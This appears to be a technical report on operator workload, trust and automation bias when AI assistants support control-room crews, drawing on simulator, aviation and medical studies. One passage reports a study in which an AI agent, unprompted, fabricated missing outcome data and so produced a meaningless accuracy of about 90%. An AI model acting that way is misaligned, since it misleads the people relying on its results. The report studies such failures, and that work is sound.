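| Too many on average | 1 in 2 minutes is probably too demanding; more than 1 a minute is very probably unacceptable | Anything above the manageable average |
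| During an upset | Under 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable; 20 to 100 is hard to cope with; more than 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes should occur in less than 1% of ten-minute periods |

The EEMUA figures became established through earlier editions. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the 2024 edition is a comprehensive update with new material on remote sites, so a team should confirm the figures in that edition before writing them into a contract.

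Alarm rates in hospitals can far exceed such limits. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which intensive care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, about one every four minutes. A nurse with two such beds would hear one every two minutes, a rate EEMUA would class as probably too demanding for a plant operator. In clinical studies, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid, and staff who hear mostly false alarms respond more slowly to real ones.

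The limits are set as a number of alarms, but workload also depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. If every alarm took 9 minutes, one alarm every 10 minutes would keep an operator occupied 90% of the time. If each took 5 minutes with the assistant, two alarms every 10 minutes would leave no spare time. The limits are therefore realistic only if most alarms need much less work than the faults in the invented plant.

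A plant can leave an AI's alerts out of its alarm count because they aren't formally alarms. The six false alerts in the upset amount to one every 10 minutes for each operator. Under either document, that is roughly the entire acceptable long-term average, without any ordinary alarms. The plant should count the AI's alerts and ordinary alarms together.

### Supervising several systems

AI that handles routine work invites managers to give one operator more units, vehicles or reactors. In the early 2000s, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues developed a formula to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it right. The largest number one person can manage is:

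N = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The operator serves the other robots while the first runs alone, and the 1 counts the robot that is getting attention.

Suppose one operator supervises several copies of the invented plant. Each has a fault every 36 minutes, and with the assistant the operator needs 5 minutes to handle it. That leaves 31 minutes of neglect time, so the operator can supervise seven plants (N = 31 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7.2). Without the assistant, interaction time is 9 minutes and the operator can supervise four. If the operator needs an extra minute to recall what each plant was doing, the limit with the assistant falls from seven to six.

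Seven plants would keep the operator busy for 35 of every 36 minutes, far above any sensible planning limit. The formula also assumes that the systems are alike and independent, that the times never vary, that no two systems need help at once, and that the operator notices each request immediately. In real plants these assumptions fail together, since a storm or a power cut can upset every site at the same moment. Even an upset at a single plant brings 50 minutes of work in 30 minutes, which is more than one operator can handle, although the formula allows that operator seven plants.

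Waiting time lowers the estimate even in calmer conditions. In 2008 Cummings and Mitchell added it to a simulation of one person controlling several drones, and the number of drones the person was predicted to manage fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from the operator losing track of the situation rather than from other drones being ahead in the queue. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the number fell by a third. A team can use the original formula to rule out an arrangement, since a ratio that fails in ideal conditions will also fail in real ones. To approve an arrangement, the team needs simulator trials in which several upsets happen at once.

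At some nuclear plants, one operator already controls two or more reactors. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes a control room of this kind, with a crew of three reactor operators, one operator for the conventional side of the plant and a supervisor. Operators from the plant worked through simulated scenarios, then rated their workload with NASA-TLX and their situation awareness with a similar questionnaire. The study gathered data for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors, and did not test AI support.

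### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere ran the experiments closest to the invented plant, using a simulation of formaldehyde production from methanol. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people took part, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. They had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the process and its procedures. Four equal groups then faced the same three scenarios, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes.

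| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No priorities | On paper | No |
| 2 | Colour-coded by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | Yes |

In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In another, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the backup started slowly. The hardest scenario combined a cooling failure with a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field worker could repair the fault.

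The AI used a probabilistic model of the process to detect the fault, forecast up to ten minutes ahead and recommend an action. A second model, trained by trial and error, calculated the exact setting for a valve or pump. Participants saw that setting only if it fell within the range the first model recommended.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people working without AI support with 25 who had it. The performance analysis covered 21 from each group. The AI group reacted faster and performed better in the two easier scenarios, but the difference was not statistically significant in the alarm flood scenario. The paper's conclusion that the AI reduced workload overstates the questionnaire results, because overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly and only frustration, one of the six ratings, was clearly lower.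 Heart rate was also lower with the AI, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another).

Participants' ratings of their own situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, but the AI group scored significantly lower when researchers asked questions during the scenarios about what was happening and what would happen next. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who followed the AI learned less about the situation than those who worked through the procedures. This is plausible, but part of the gap may come from the test itself, because Amazu and colleagues list some different questions for the AI group, including what the AI's suggestion was about.

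*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the alarm flood in data from 47 participants. On average across all scenarios, the AI group rated its workload lower and followed the correct settings more accurately. In the flood, its accuracy fell and its workload rating rose. The AI's recommended cooling settings changed constantly and abruptly during the flood, so following them became demanding in itself. The abstract reports that situation awareness increased, but the results describe it as lower with the AI.

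Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the AI act by itself in such floods, or having people handle them without following its advice exactly. If the AI acted by itself, operators would not have to copy settings, but it would also have more authority when they are least able to check it.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes behaviour during the sessions that helps explain the results. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps. Those who tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedures together sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to. A plant can't rely on instructions alone to make a crew ignore unimportant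 alarms.

Prioritising the alarms, which takes no AI, had clearer benefits in the flood. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues compared the two groups that used paper procedures. The group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors in the flood (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor temperature under control for longer (p = 0.002). The groups differed little in the easier scenarios. Seven of the 31 comparisons between these groups were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. Any one of the seven could be a fluke, but probably not all of them are. A plant should therefore prioritise its alarms before buying an AI assistant to help operators cope with them.

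These papers all come from one research programme using one simulator, so they aren't independent evidence. The participants were also new to the plant. Licensed operators may benefit less from advice. In Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator experiment, the level of automation had no effect on licensed operators' workload.

### More recent studies of AI support

The same researchers later found more direct evidence of lower mental load. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants and corrected for differences that existed before the task. Pupils were smaller in the group with AI support (p = 0.0029), which suggests less mental effort. Heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity did not differ significantly. Less effort is desirable if the AI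 has removed needless work, but pupils would also be smaller if participants had stopped thinking about the plant.

AI support can look especially helpful when workload is measured only by participants' ratings. Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, asked seven people to monitor a simulated drone mission with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 fell from 2.29 to 1.43 for mental demand, from 2.43 to 1.43 for effort and from 2.86 to 1.86 for frustration. Each task lasted about five minutes, and the participants knew when they had help. The work was not very demanding even without the AI, so the study can't show how the assistant would affect overloaded operators. Saha and colleagues call the results preliminary.

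*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* combines ratings with objective measures from production lines. It reports that as automation increased, operators' workload fell, but so did their ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations. The abstract does not give the number of operators or the size of either effect, so the paper is only weak evidence that a lower average workload can hide a worse peak.

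Of the studies from 2025 and 2026, only the reactor study clearly used trained control room operators, but it relied on ratings and did not test AI support. Control rooms already use AI advice. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) gives the example of GridOptions at the grid operator TenneT, where renewable energy makes congestion more frequent and safety margins narrower.

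A plant can time its own crews instead of waiting for better studies. The invented plant's figure of 5 minutes per fault, like its takeover times, should come from timing trained operators in a simulated upset. If each fault takes one minute longer under those conditions, the work in the upset rises from 62 minutes to 72, and the two operators still have only 60.

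## Measuring trust and automation bias

The assistant in the invented plant cuts the time spent on a fault from 9 minutes to 5, mainly because operators no longer work out the whole diagnosis themselves. The saving is safe only if they accept right recommendations and stop wrong ones. Asking operators how much they trust the assistant won't show whether they do this, because trust is an attitude rather than behaviour. The plant has to measure both their trust and their reliance, which is how they act on the recommendations.

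### How trust forms

According to Lee and See, operators form beliefs about a system from information and experience, and trust grows out of these beliefs. Trust then produces an intention to rely on the system, which operators carry out if nothing prevents them. Workload, lack of time and confidence in their own skill can all keep trust from leading to reliance. Two operators who trust an assistant equally may therefore use it differently, for example if one of them is sure of finding a fault faster alone.

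The beliefs concern the system's performance (how well it has worked), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these is fragile. If an operator trusts the assistant only because its last 30 answers were right, they have no other reason to trust it when the next one is wrong. If they also know that it uses pressure and flow readings, they can consider whether a bad reading caused the error, and may keep trusting it on other faults.

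People also form trust without first-hand experience. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. In another, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. A vendor's presentation or a remark at shift change can therefore set operators' trust in an assistant before it has diagnosed anything.

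Appearance matters because people respond to machines partly as they respond to each other. Dominant users tend to prefer software that says "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this", even though neither phrase contains any evidence about the fault. Operators can also lose cues they relied on. A boiler operator quoted by Lee and See used to judge the boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable being away from them after the plant brought in computers.

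Calibration, the match between trust and reliability, can look good on average and still be poor. Suppose a shift has 20 faults, 15 involving valves and pumps and 5 involving sensors. If the assistant is right on 99% of the first group and 83% of the second, its overall accuracy is 95% (14.85 + 4.15 = 19 of 20). An operator who expects 95% everywhere trusts it slightly too little on valves and pumps and far too much on sensors. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that differs from one function to another. A questionnaire should therefore ask about each kind of fault separately.

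### Following wrong advice and missing what the AI did not flag

Researchers divide automation bias errors into commission errors, in which an operator follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which an operator misses a problem because the AI did not flag it. For example, a crew might not notice that a pump is losing suction because the assistant gave no alert. Tests that use only wrong recommendations do not measure omission errors.

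In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment that became the model for later work. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

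Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although instruments on the same screen contradicted it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they got an average of 83 right, compared with 72 for the group without it. The aid therefore raised the overall score from 83.7 to 88.7, and participants did worse with it only on the events where it failed.

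These students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, when it was 94% reliable in each. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they trusted it too little, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. They were taking part for course credit and had little at stake, so the error rates may not apply to a control room. But a plant that relies on a survey could miss the same gap between what operators think of an aid and how they use it.

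### How attention and workload produce these errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Moving attention away from something that rarely fails is a reasonable use of limited time. But each time operators skip a check without harm, they find the next one easier to skip, until they notice a failure.

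An upset in the invented plant already creates 50 minutes of work in half an hour, and the two operators have only 60 minutes between them. If a thorough check added 2 minutes to each of the 10 faults, the work would rise to 70 minutes. Even a conscientious crew would have to skip some checks, and the plant can only influence which ones.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied a task much like the plant's. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in which valves could block, leak or stick open and sensors could fail. They had an automated aid to help them manage faults. One version named the fault, another also listed the right actions, and a third carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The aid improved performance and reduced workload. Complacency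 and automation bias appeared with all three versions, so leaving the choice of action to people did not protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers can measure reliance in the simulation because each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses, so researchers can see who checked. In earlier studies with the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it fully, and the tendency was stronger in people who had never seen the aid fail during training. Few participants who had opened every necessary reading followed a wrong diagnosis.

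Some did, though. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people come to follow wrong advice. They may not look at all the evidence, they may see that it contradicts the aid and follow the aid anyway, or they may look at the contradicting reading without taking it in. The plant's issue log requires crews to check the pressure difference across the column before they accept advice about its level. A record of opened screens can prove only that the reading was in front of the crew, so testers have to ask them afterwards what it was to find out whether they took it in.

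### Comparing what people say with what they do

Professionals can misjudge their own reliance too. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recounts cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists use the same AI agent for 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up this information from the same variables it then used for the prediction, so the resulting accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submitted analyses contained this mistake. Participants who trusted the agent more felt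 more confident and reported less mental effort, but raters did not judge their work to be better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses for larger studies.

A plant should therefore base its decisions on behaviour and use questionnaires to help explain that behaviour. Testers give crews a mixture of right and wrong recommendations and count how often the crews reject each kind. They also need a baseline from crews who diagnose the same faults unaided. For example, crews with the assistant might reject half of the wrong recommendations. If unaided crews misdiagnose 40% of the same faults, the difficulty of the faults accounts for most of the errors. If unaided crews get nearly all of them right, as the unaided students in Skitka's experiment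 did, the result is strong evidence of automation bias.

### A formula for joint accuracy

The two rates can be combined into the accuracy of operator and AI together. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *u* the needless override rate and *d* the catch rate. The pair can handle a fault correctly in two ways. Either the AI is right and the operator accepts its recommendation, with probability p(1 − u), or the AI is wrong and the operator detects and corrects the error, with probability (1 − p)d. Adding them gives:

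joint accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)d

The formula assumes that every needless override ends in an error. With p = 0.95, u = 0.02 and d = 0.30, joint accuracy is 0.931 + 0.015, or 94.6%, which is lower than the AI's 95% alone. If the catch rate d is 0.60 instead, joint accuracy rises to 96.1%.

The assistant makes 14,600 recommendations a year, of which 13,870 are right and 730 are wrong. If operators override 2% of the right recommendations, they introduce about 277 errors. If they also catch 30% of the wrong ones, they correct 219, leaving the plant with about 58 more errors than with no review. If they catch 60%, they correct 438, and the plant has about 161 fewer errors than with no review.

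Review improves accuracy when operators repair more errors than they create:

(1 − p)d > pu, or equally d/u > p/(1 − p)

At 95% accuracy, the right-hand side is 19, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the needless override rate for review to improve accuracy. At 99.5%, it must be more than 199 times that rate. Even with a catch rate of 60%, operators could then reject no more than about 3 in every 1,000 correct recommendations. Reviewers can therefore make a very accurate system less accurate by rejecting correct recommendations at a rate that would be harmless with a weaker system.

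The assumption about overrides often overstates their harm, because an operator who rejects a right recommendation may choose another response that works just as well. If half of all needless overrides end this way and the AI is 95% accurate, a crew improves on the AI when its catch rate is more than 9.5 times its override rate. Even the crew with a catch rate of 30% and an override rate of 2% would then improve on the AI, since its ratio is 15.

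Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a wrong recommendation on a dangerous fault does ten times as much harm as a needless override. Review then reduces harm whenever the ratio exceeds 1.9, even if review lowers the share of right answers. The team should agree on how much weight to give each kind of error before seeing the test results, or it may choose the weight that makes the design look acceptable.

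### Experiments with doctors

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can give many doctors the same cases with known answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its suggestions were correct for all 10 practice images but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

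When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 20%, 25% and 46% of the time, respectively. These results fit the formula, with the suggestions right on 70% of the 40 images. Skitka's results also fit it if the aid's six silences and six wrong instructions both count as errors.

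| People reviewing | AI alone | Needless overrides | Catch rate | Ratio needed | Ratio reached | People and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's experiment | 88% | 6% | 47% | 7.3 | 8.3 | 89% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 70% | 20% | 20% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 70% | 19% | 25% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 70% | 18% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 71% |

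Only the students and the most experienced radiologists beat the AI, each by about one percentage point. The students' margin is doubtful because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. The most experienced group had five radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues planted the AI's errors, so its 70% accuracy reflects the experiment's design rather than the performance of a real product.

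The rates at which operators catch wrong recommendations matter more for the plant. Earlier calculations used a rate of 80%, and nobody in the table comes close to that. At 40%, 438 wrong recommendations a year would reach the process instead of 146. Of the 110 wrong recommendations on the three dangerous faults in a shift, operators would miss about 66 instead of 22. The plant should use 40% until its own crews demonstrate a higher rate.

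Stein describes a large randomised study in 13 US states in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, the AI improves accuracy overall if its advice is flawed in less than about a fifth of cases. This assumes clinicians would respond to errors as they did in the study, but they might check less if errors were rare. Explanations made little difference, as biased advice with explanations still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

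### Professionals using language models

Randomised trials with chatbots have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, although this comparison somewhat favours the model because the researchers wrote its prompts. The physicians who could use GPT-4 made little use of its better diagnostic performance.

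Goh and colleagues published a second trial in 2025, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about as high as the model alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case. A hospital may accept that delay, but an operator with six minutes to cut the feed could not. Stein reports that in a chest pain trial, GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy from 47% to 65% in one patient group and from 63% to 80% in another. These gains don't measure a catch rate, because each one combines the effect of good advice that physicians accepted with that of bad advice they may or may not have rejected.

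In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The training did not eliminate automation bias, though it may have reduced it. The study could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

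The models in these trials are older than those professionals use now. Better models make fewer errors, which raises *p* and makes useful review harder. People may also find the errors of newer models harder to recognise, because the mistakes that remain are less likely to be obvious, but these trials can't establish whether they do.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people or AI alone (a standardised difference of −0.23, usually considered small). Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involve creating something, such as text, tended to show gains.

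The combination usually outperformed both people and the AI when people were better to begin with, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. One reason, according to the formula, is that people need a higher ratio of catches to needless overrides to improve on a more accurate AI. The later trials with physicians fit this pattern, since GPT-4 with a physician did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone in either of the comparisons by Goh and colleagues.

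These results count against a common argument in safety cases, that adding a person to review an AI's output must improve safety. They do not justify running a hazardous plant without operators. The experiments score only the participant's answers, usually weighting all mistakes equally, and end once the participant answers. Operators also notice that a sensor has been under repair, see the effects of a response and can reverse it.

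### Does expertise protect?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found some support for the idea that automation bias mainly affects students and casual participants, which would make it less of a concern for a plant with experienced crews. Nine of the studies it collected had evidence of automation bias, and four did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that found bias had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies found bias in experts doing realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker.

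Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants with no incentive to check. The counts are rough, because one study appears twice in the list of nine and the breakdown adds up to ten. The studies also differed in more than expertise. Most of those that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis, so task difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

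The evidence that expertise does not fully protect against automation bias is stronger, because it comes from experts who received wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the images that came with a false suggestion. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and they mostly followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Stein describes how operators of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and a US aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. An analysis of those incidents attributed them partly to unwarranted trust in the system's classification of targets, and to training that put too little emphasis on verifying it independently.

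Stein concludes from two systematic reviews that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make both kinds of error. The evidence so far best supports this conclusion. Expertise gives operators an independent idea of what the fault might be, which raises the catch rate only if they use it. In Ma and colleagues' study, experts more often broke the task into steps and questioned the agent's assumptions, but they finished less of the work in the time available. Operators dealing with an upset seldom have time to work this way.

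Experts may also be more confident, which could raise the needless override rate. A crew that catches 60% of errors but rejects 4% of correct recommendations has a ratio of 15 and scores 94.2%. That is lower than the assistant alone, and lower than a crew that catches the same share of errors but rejects fewer correct recommendations. Plant managers can't tell which kind of crew they have from its years of experience.

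Adding a second person helps less than it would if the two checked independently. Two operators who each independently caught 30% of wrong recommendations would together catch 51% (1 − 0.7²), but in experiments that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that the other has checked. People made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but merely having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. A plant that tries to increase personal accountability also has to watch the needless override rate, because fear of blame can raise it.

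Choosing sceptical operators is no solution either. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency detected 53% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected only 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do. One surprising result can't prove this explanation, but it is a good reason not to select operators by their general attitude to machines.

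### Rejecting good advice

Researchers call the opposite failure disuse, or under-reliance. It attracts less attention than automation bias because it rarely appears in accident reports, yet it can reduce accuracy just as much. A crew that caught every wrong recommendation but rejected one right recommendation in ten would score 90.5% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05), making it nearly twice as likely to get a fault wrong as the assistant alone.

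People may hold machines to a stricter standard than colleagues. Lee and See cite research in which people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. One possible reason is that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner but remain solely responsible when working with a machine.

Failures of the aid also had stronger effects than a run of reliable work in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among 157 people who received course advice from a simulated adviser. Seeing the adviser make an error lowered their trust in the adviser, but seeing the AI correct it did not raise their trust in the AI. These people received advice and did not operate anything,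 so the parallel with a control room is loose.

Correcting an AI can itself reduce trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review a simulated system that located objects in images. Those who redrew the system's boxes trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. It made no difference whether they believed the system was learning from them. All groups thought it was getting worse over time, although its accuracy never changed. Corrections had no such effect in two further experiments, in which people adjusted which words best identified the topic of a text, which is partly a matter of opinion.

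Fault diagnosis is closer to the images, because a valve either sticks or doesn't. A plant that asks operators to correct every wrong diagnosis gets useful data for retraining, but it also gives them a vivid record of failures and no comparable record of successes. The plant should tell operators how many diagnoses were right and how many were wrong for each kind of fault.

Operators often have specific reasons for doubt. In the survey for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, seafarers and nautical students worried that the collision-avoidance assistant would give wrong advice if sensors failed or someone jammed or faked the GPS signal. They questioned whether it could handle successive encounters in heavy traffic, as opposed to one ship at a time. Many feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic themselves. Age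 and experience at sea made no significant difference to their trust, so a dislike of new technology among older officers doesn't explain the doubts.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 power grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators considered automation essential because wind and other variable power sources require more active balancing of the grid. They were also concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the answers fit Lee and See's point that people judge a new system partly by the category they put it in. If operators see a new system as yet another tool to manage, removing some old tools might change their minds even if better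 accuracy figures don't.

The seafarers' doubts about sensors could be well calibrated. A vendor who measures 95% accuracy with working sensors has not shown that the AI is as accurate when one is faulty. If accuracy then falls to 60%, the catch rate needs to be only 1.5 times the needless override rate for review to be worthwhile. A plant that treats every rejection as resistance to change would then discourage a useful habit. It is better to ask operators for their reason and test it, for instance by feeding the assistant false readings in the simulator.

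Under-reliance is also hard for operators to correct on their own. If they reject correct advice and manage the fault another way, they usually get no sign that the assistant was right, whereas the mistake of following wrong advice eventually shows up in the process. In the invented plant, the maintenance technician who opens up a valve or a sensor knows what the fault was. The plant sends that finding, along with the assistant's recommendation, to the operator who rejected the diagnosis.

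## Designing what the operator sees and when

An operator needs a reason to doubt a wrong diagnosis before rejecting it, and in a control room that reason usually has to appear on a screen. The screen also affects how long the operator takes to find that reason.

NRC staff review control room displays against NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, a companion to NUREG-0711, the guide on human factors programmes. Both are non-binding guidance. The fourth revision of NUREG-0700 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) lists minor updates to five sections and a new section on how displays work together. Apart from readability edits made throughout the document, it lists no changes to the section on automation. The criteria below follow the 2020 text.

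### What to show

| What to show | Error it should prevent | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI is doing and intends to do | Missing a failure that automatic control hides | Temperature steady, but cooling valve 85% open and still opening |
| The data it used | Following advice based on a bad sensor | The level sensor's reading and when a technician last checked it |
| Its confidence | Trusting every answer equally | "Right on 83 of the last 100 sensor faults" |
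| Its known limits | Relying on it in conditions it was not built for | "Not tested during a restart" |
| Its reasons | Accepting a diagnosis that other readings contradict | "If the sensor has drifted, the pressure difference should be steady" |
| How to correct or stop it | Hesitating, or believing it has stopped when it has not | A stop control that confirms when the AI is off |

Operators need to see what the AI is doing because automatic control can hide a failure, as with the cooling leak in the invented plant. The NRC gives the example of automation that keeps a leaking tank full by pumping in more water. Showing the pump and the automation's current goal alongside the water level could reveal the leak, which the level alone would hide. Operators still have to notice the display. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, several participants at first overlooked the AI's suggestions.

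The NRC also wants operators to see the AI's inputs and their quality. This would help when a sensor drifts, but showing more about the inputs can backfire. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people corrected wrong advice less often when it was broken down by type of data than when it was given as a single piece of advice. A plant should therefore test an input display with bad inputs before assuming it helps.

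Confidence displays are meant to stop operators from trusting the assistant equally on all faults, but they work only if the stated confidence matches how often the assistant is right. If it reports 95% confidence on sensor faults but is right on 83% of them, the display makes the operator's trust less well calibrated. The scale also matters. The NRC describes one that runs from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), on which a busy operator could easily mistake 0.5 for even odds. A count of the assistant's past results is probably safer.

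In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who assessed claims with an AI's help followed its advice more often when its certainty was high, but explaining the uncertainty to them did not reduce how often they followed wrong advice. A confidence display also cannot expose an error that the AI makes with high confidence, such as the one about the flooding column.

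For known limits, the NRC asks for a warning when a problem is beyond the system's capabilities or when its inputs leave the range in which it works reliably. A check on input ranges is easier to build because engineers can set the ranges in advance. It would catch a pressure reading higher than any in the training data, but would miss a false reading from a drifted sensor if the value stayed within the set range.

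Operators should also be able to redirect or stop the automation and take control, except where automation is mandatory or the task is beyond human ability. The NRC wants the system to confirm when it receives a command and again when it completes the action. The second confirmation matters most in a handover, when an operator might otherwise assume that the AI has stopped controlling a valve.

### Why explanations also support wrong advice

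The NRC argues for explanations on the grounds that operators will not use automation if they cannot understand the basis for its advice. In the experiments, people followed a good deal of advice without any explanation, and explanations made them follow more of it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations improved overall results because people followed more of the correct advice, but they did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

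The invented plant would gain much less from this. If its operators reject only 2% of correct recommendations, explanations could prevent at most 277 needless overrides a year. Explanations would not stop operators from accepting wrong recommendations.

An assistant's explanation supports whatever it has recommended, even if the recommendation is wrong. For example, an assistant that wrongly concludes that a column's level sensor has drifted may point out that the reading rose suddenly and that this sensor has drifted before. Both statements can be true while the column floods. The operator therefore needs to check whether another reading contradicts the assistant's conclusion, not just whether the explanation makes sense.

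Reading an explanation also takes attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people who reviewed an AI's changes to a shift plan. When the AI explained its changes, they looked less at the plan and more at the explanation. They liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were. The study concludes that they took the explanations as reassurance and did not really evaluate them.

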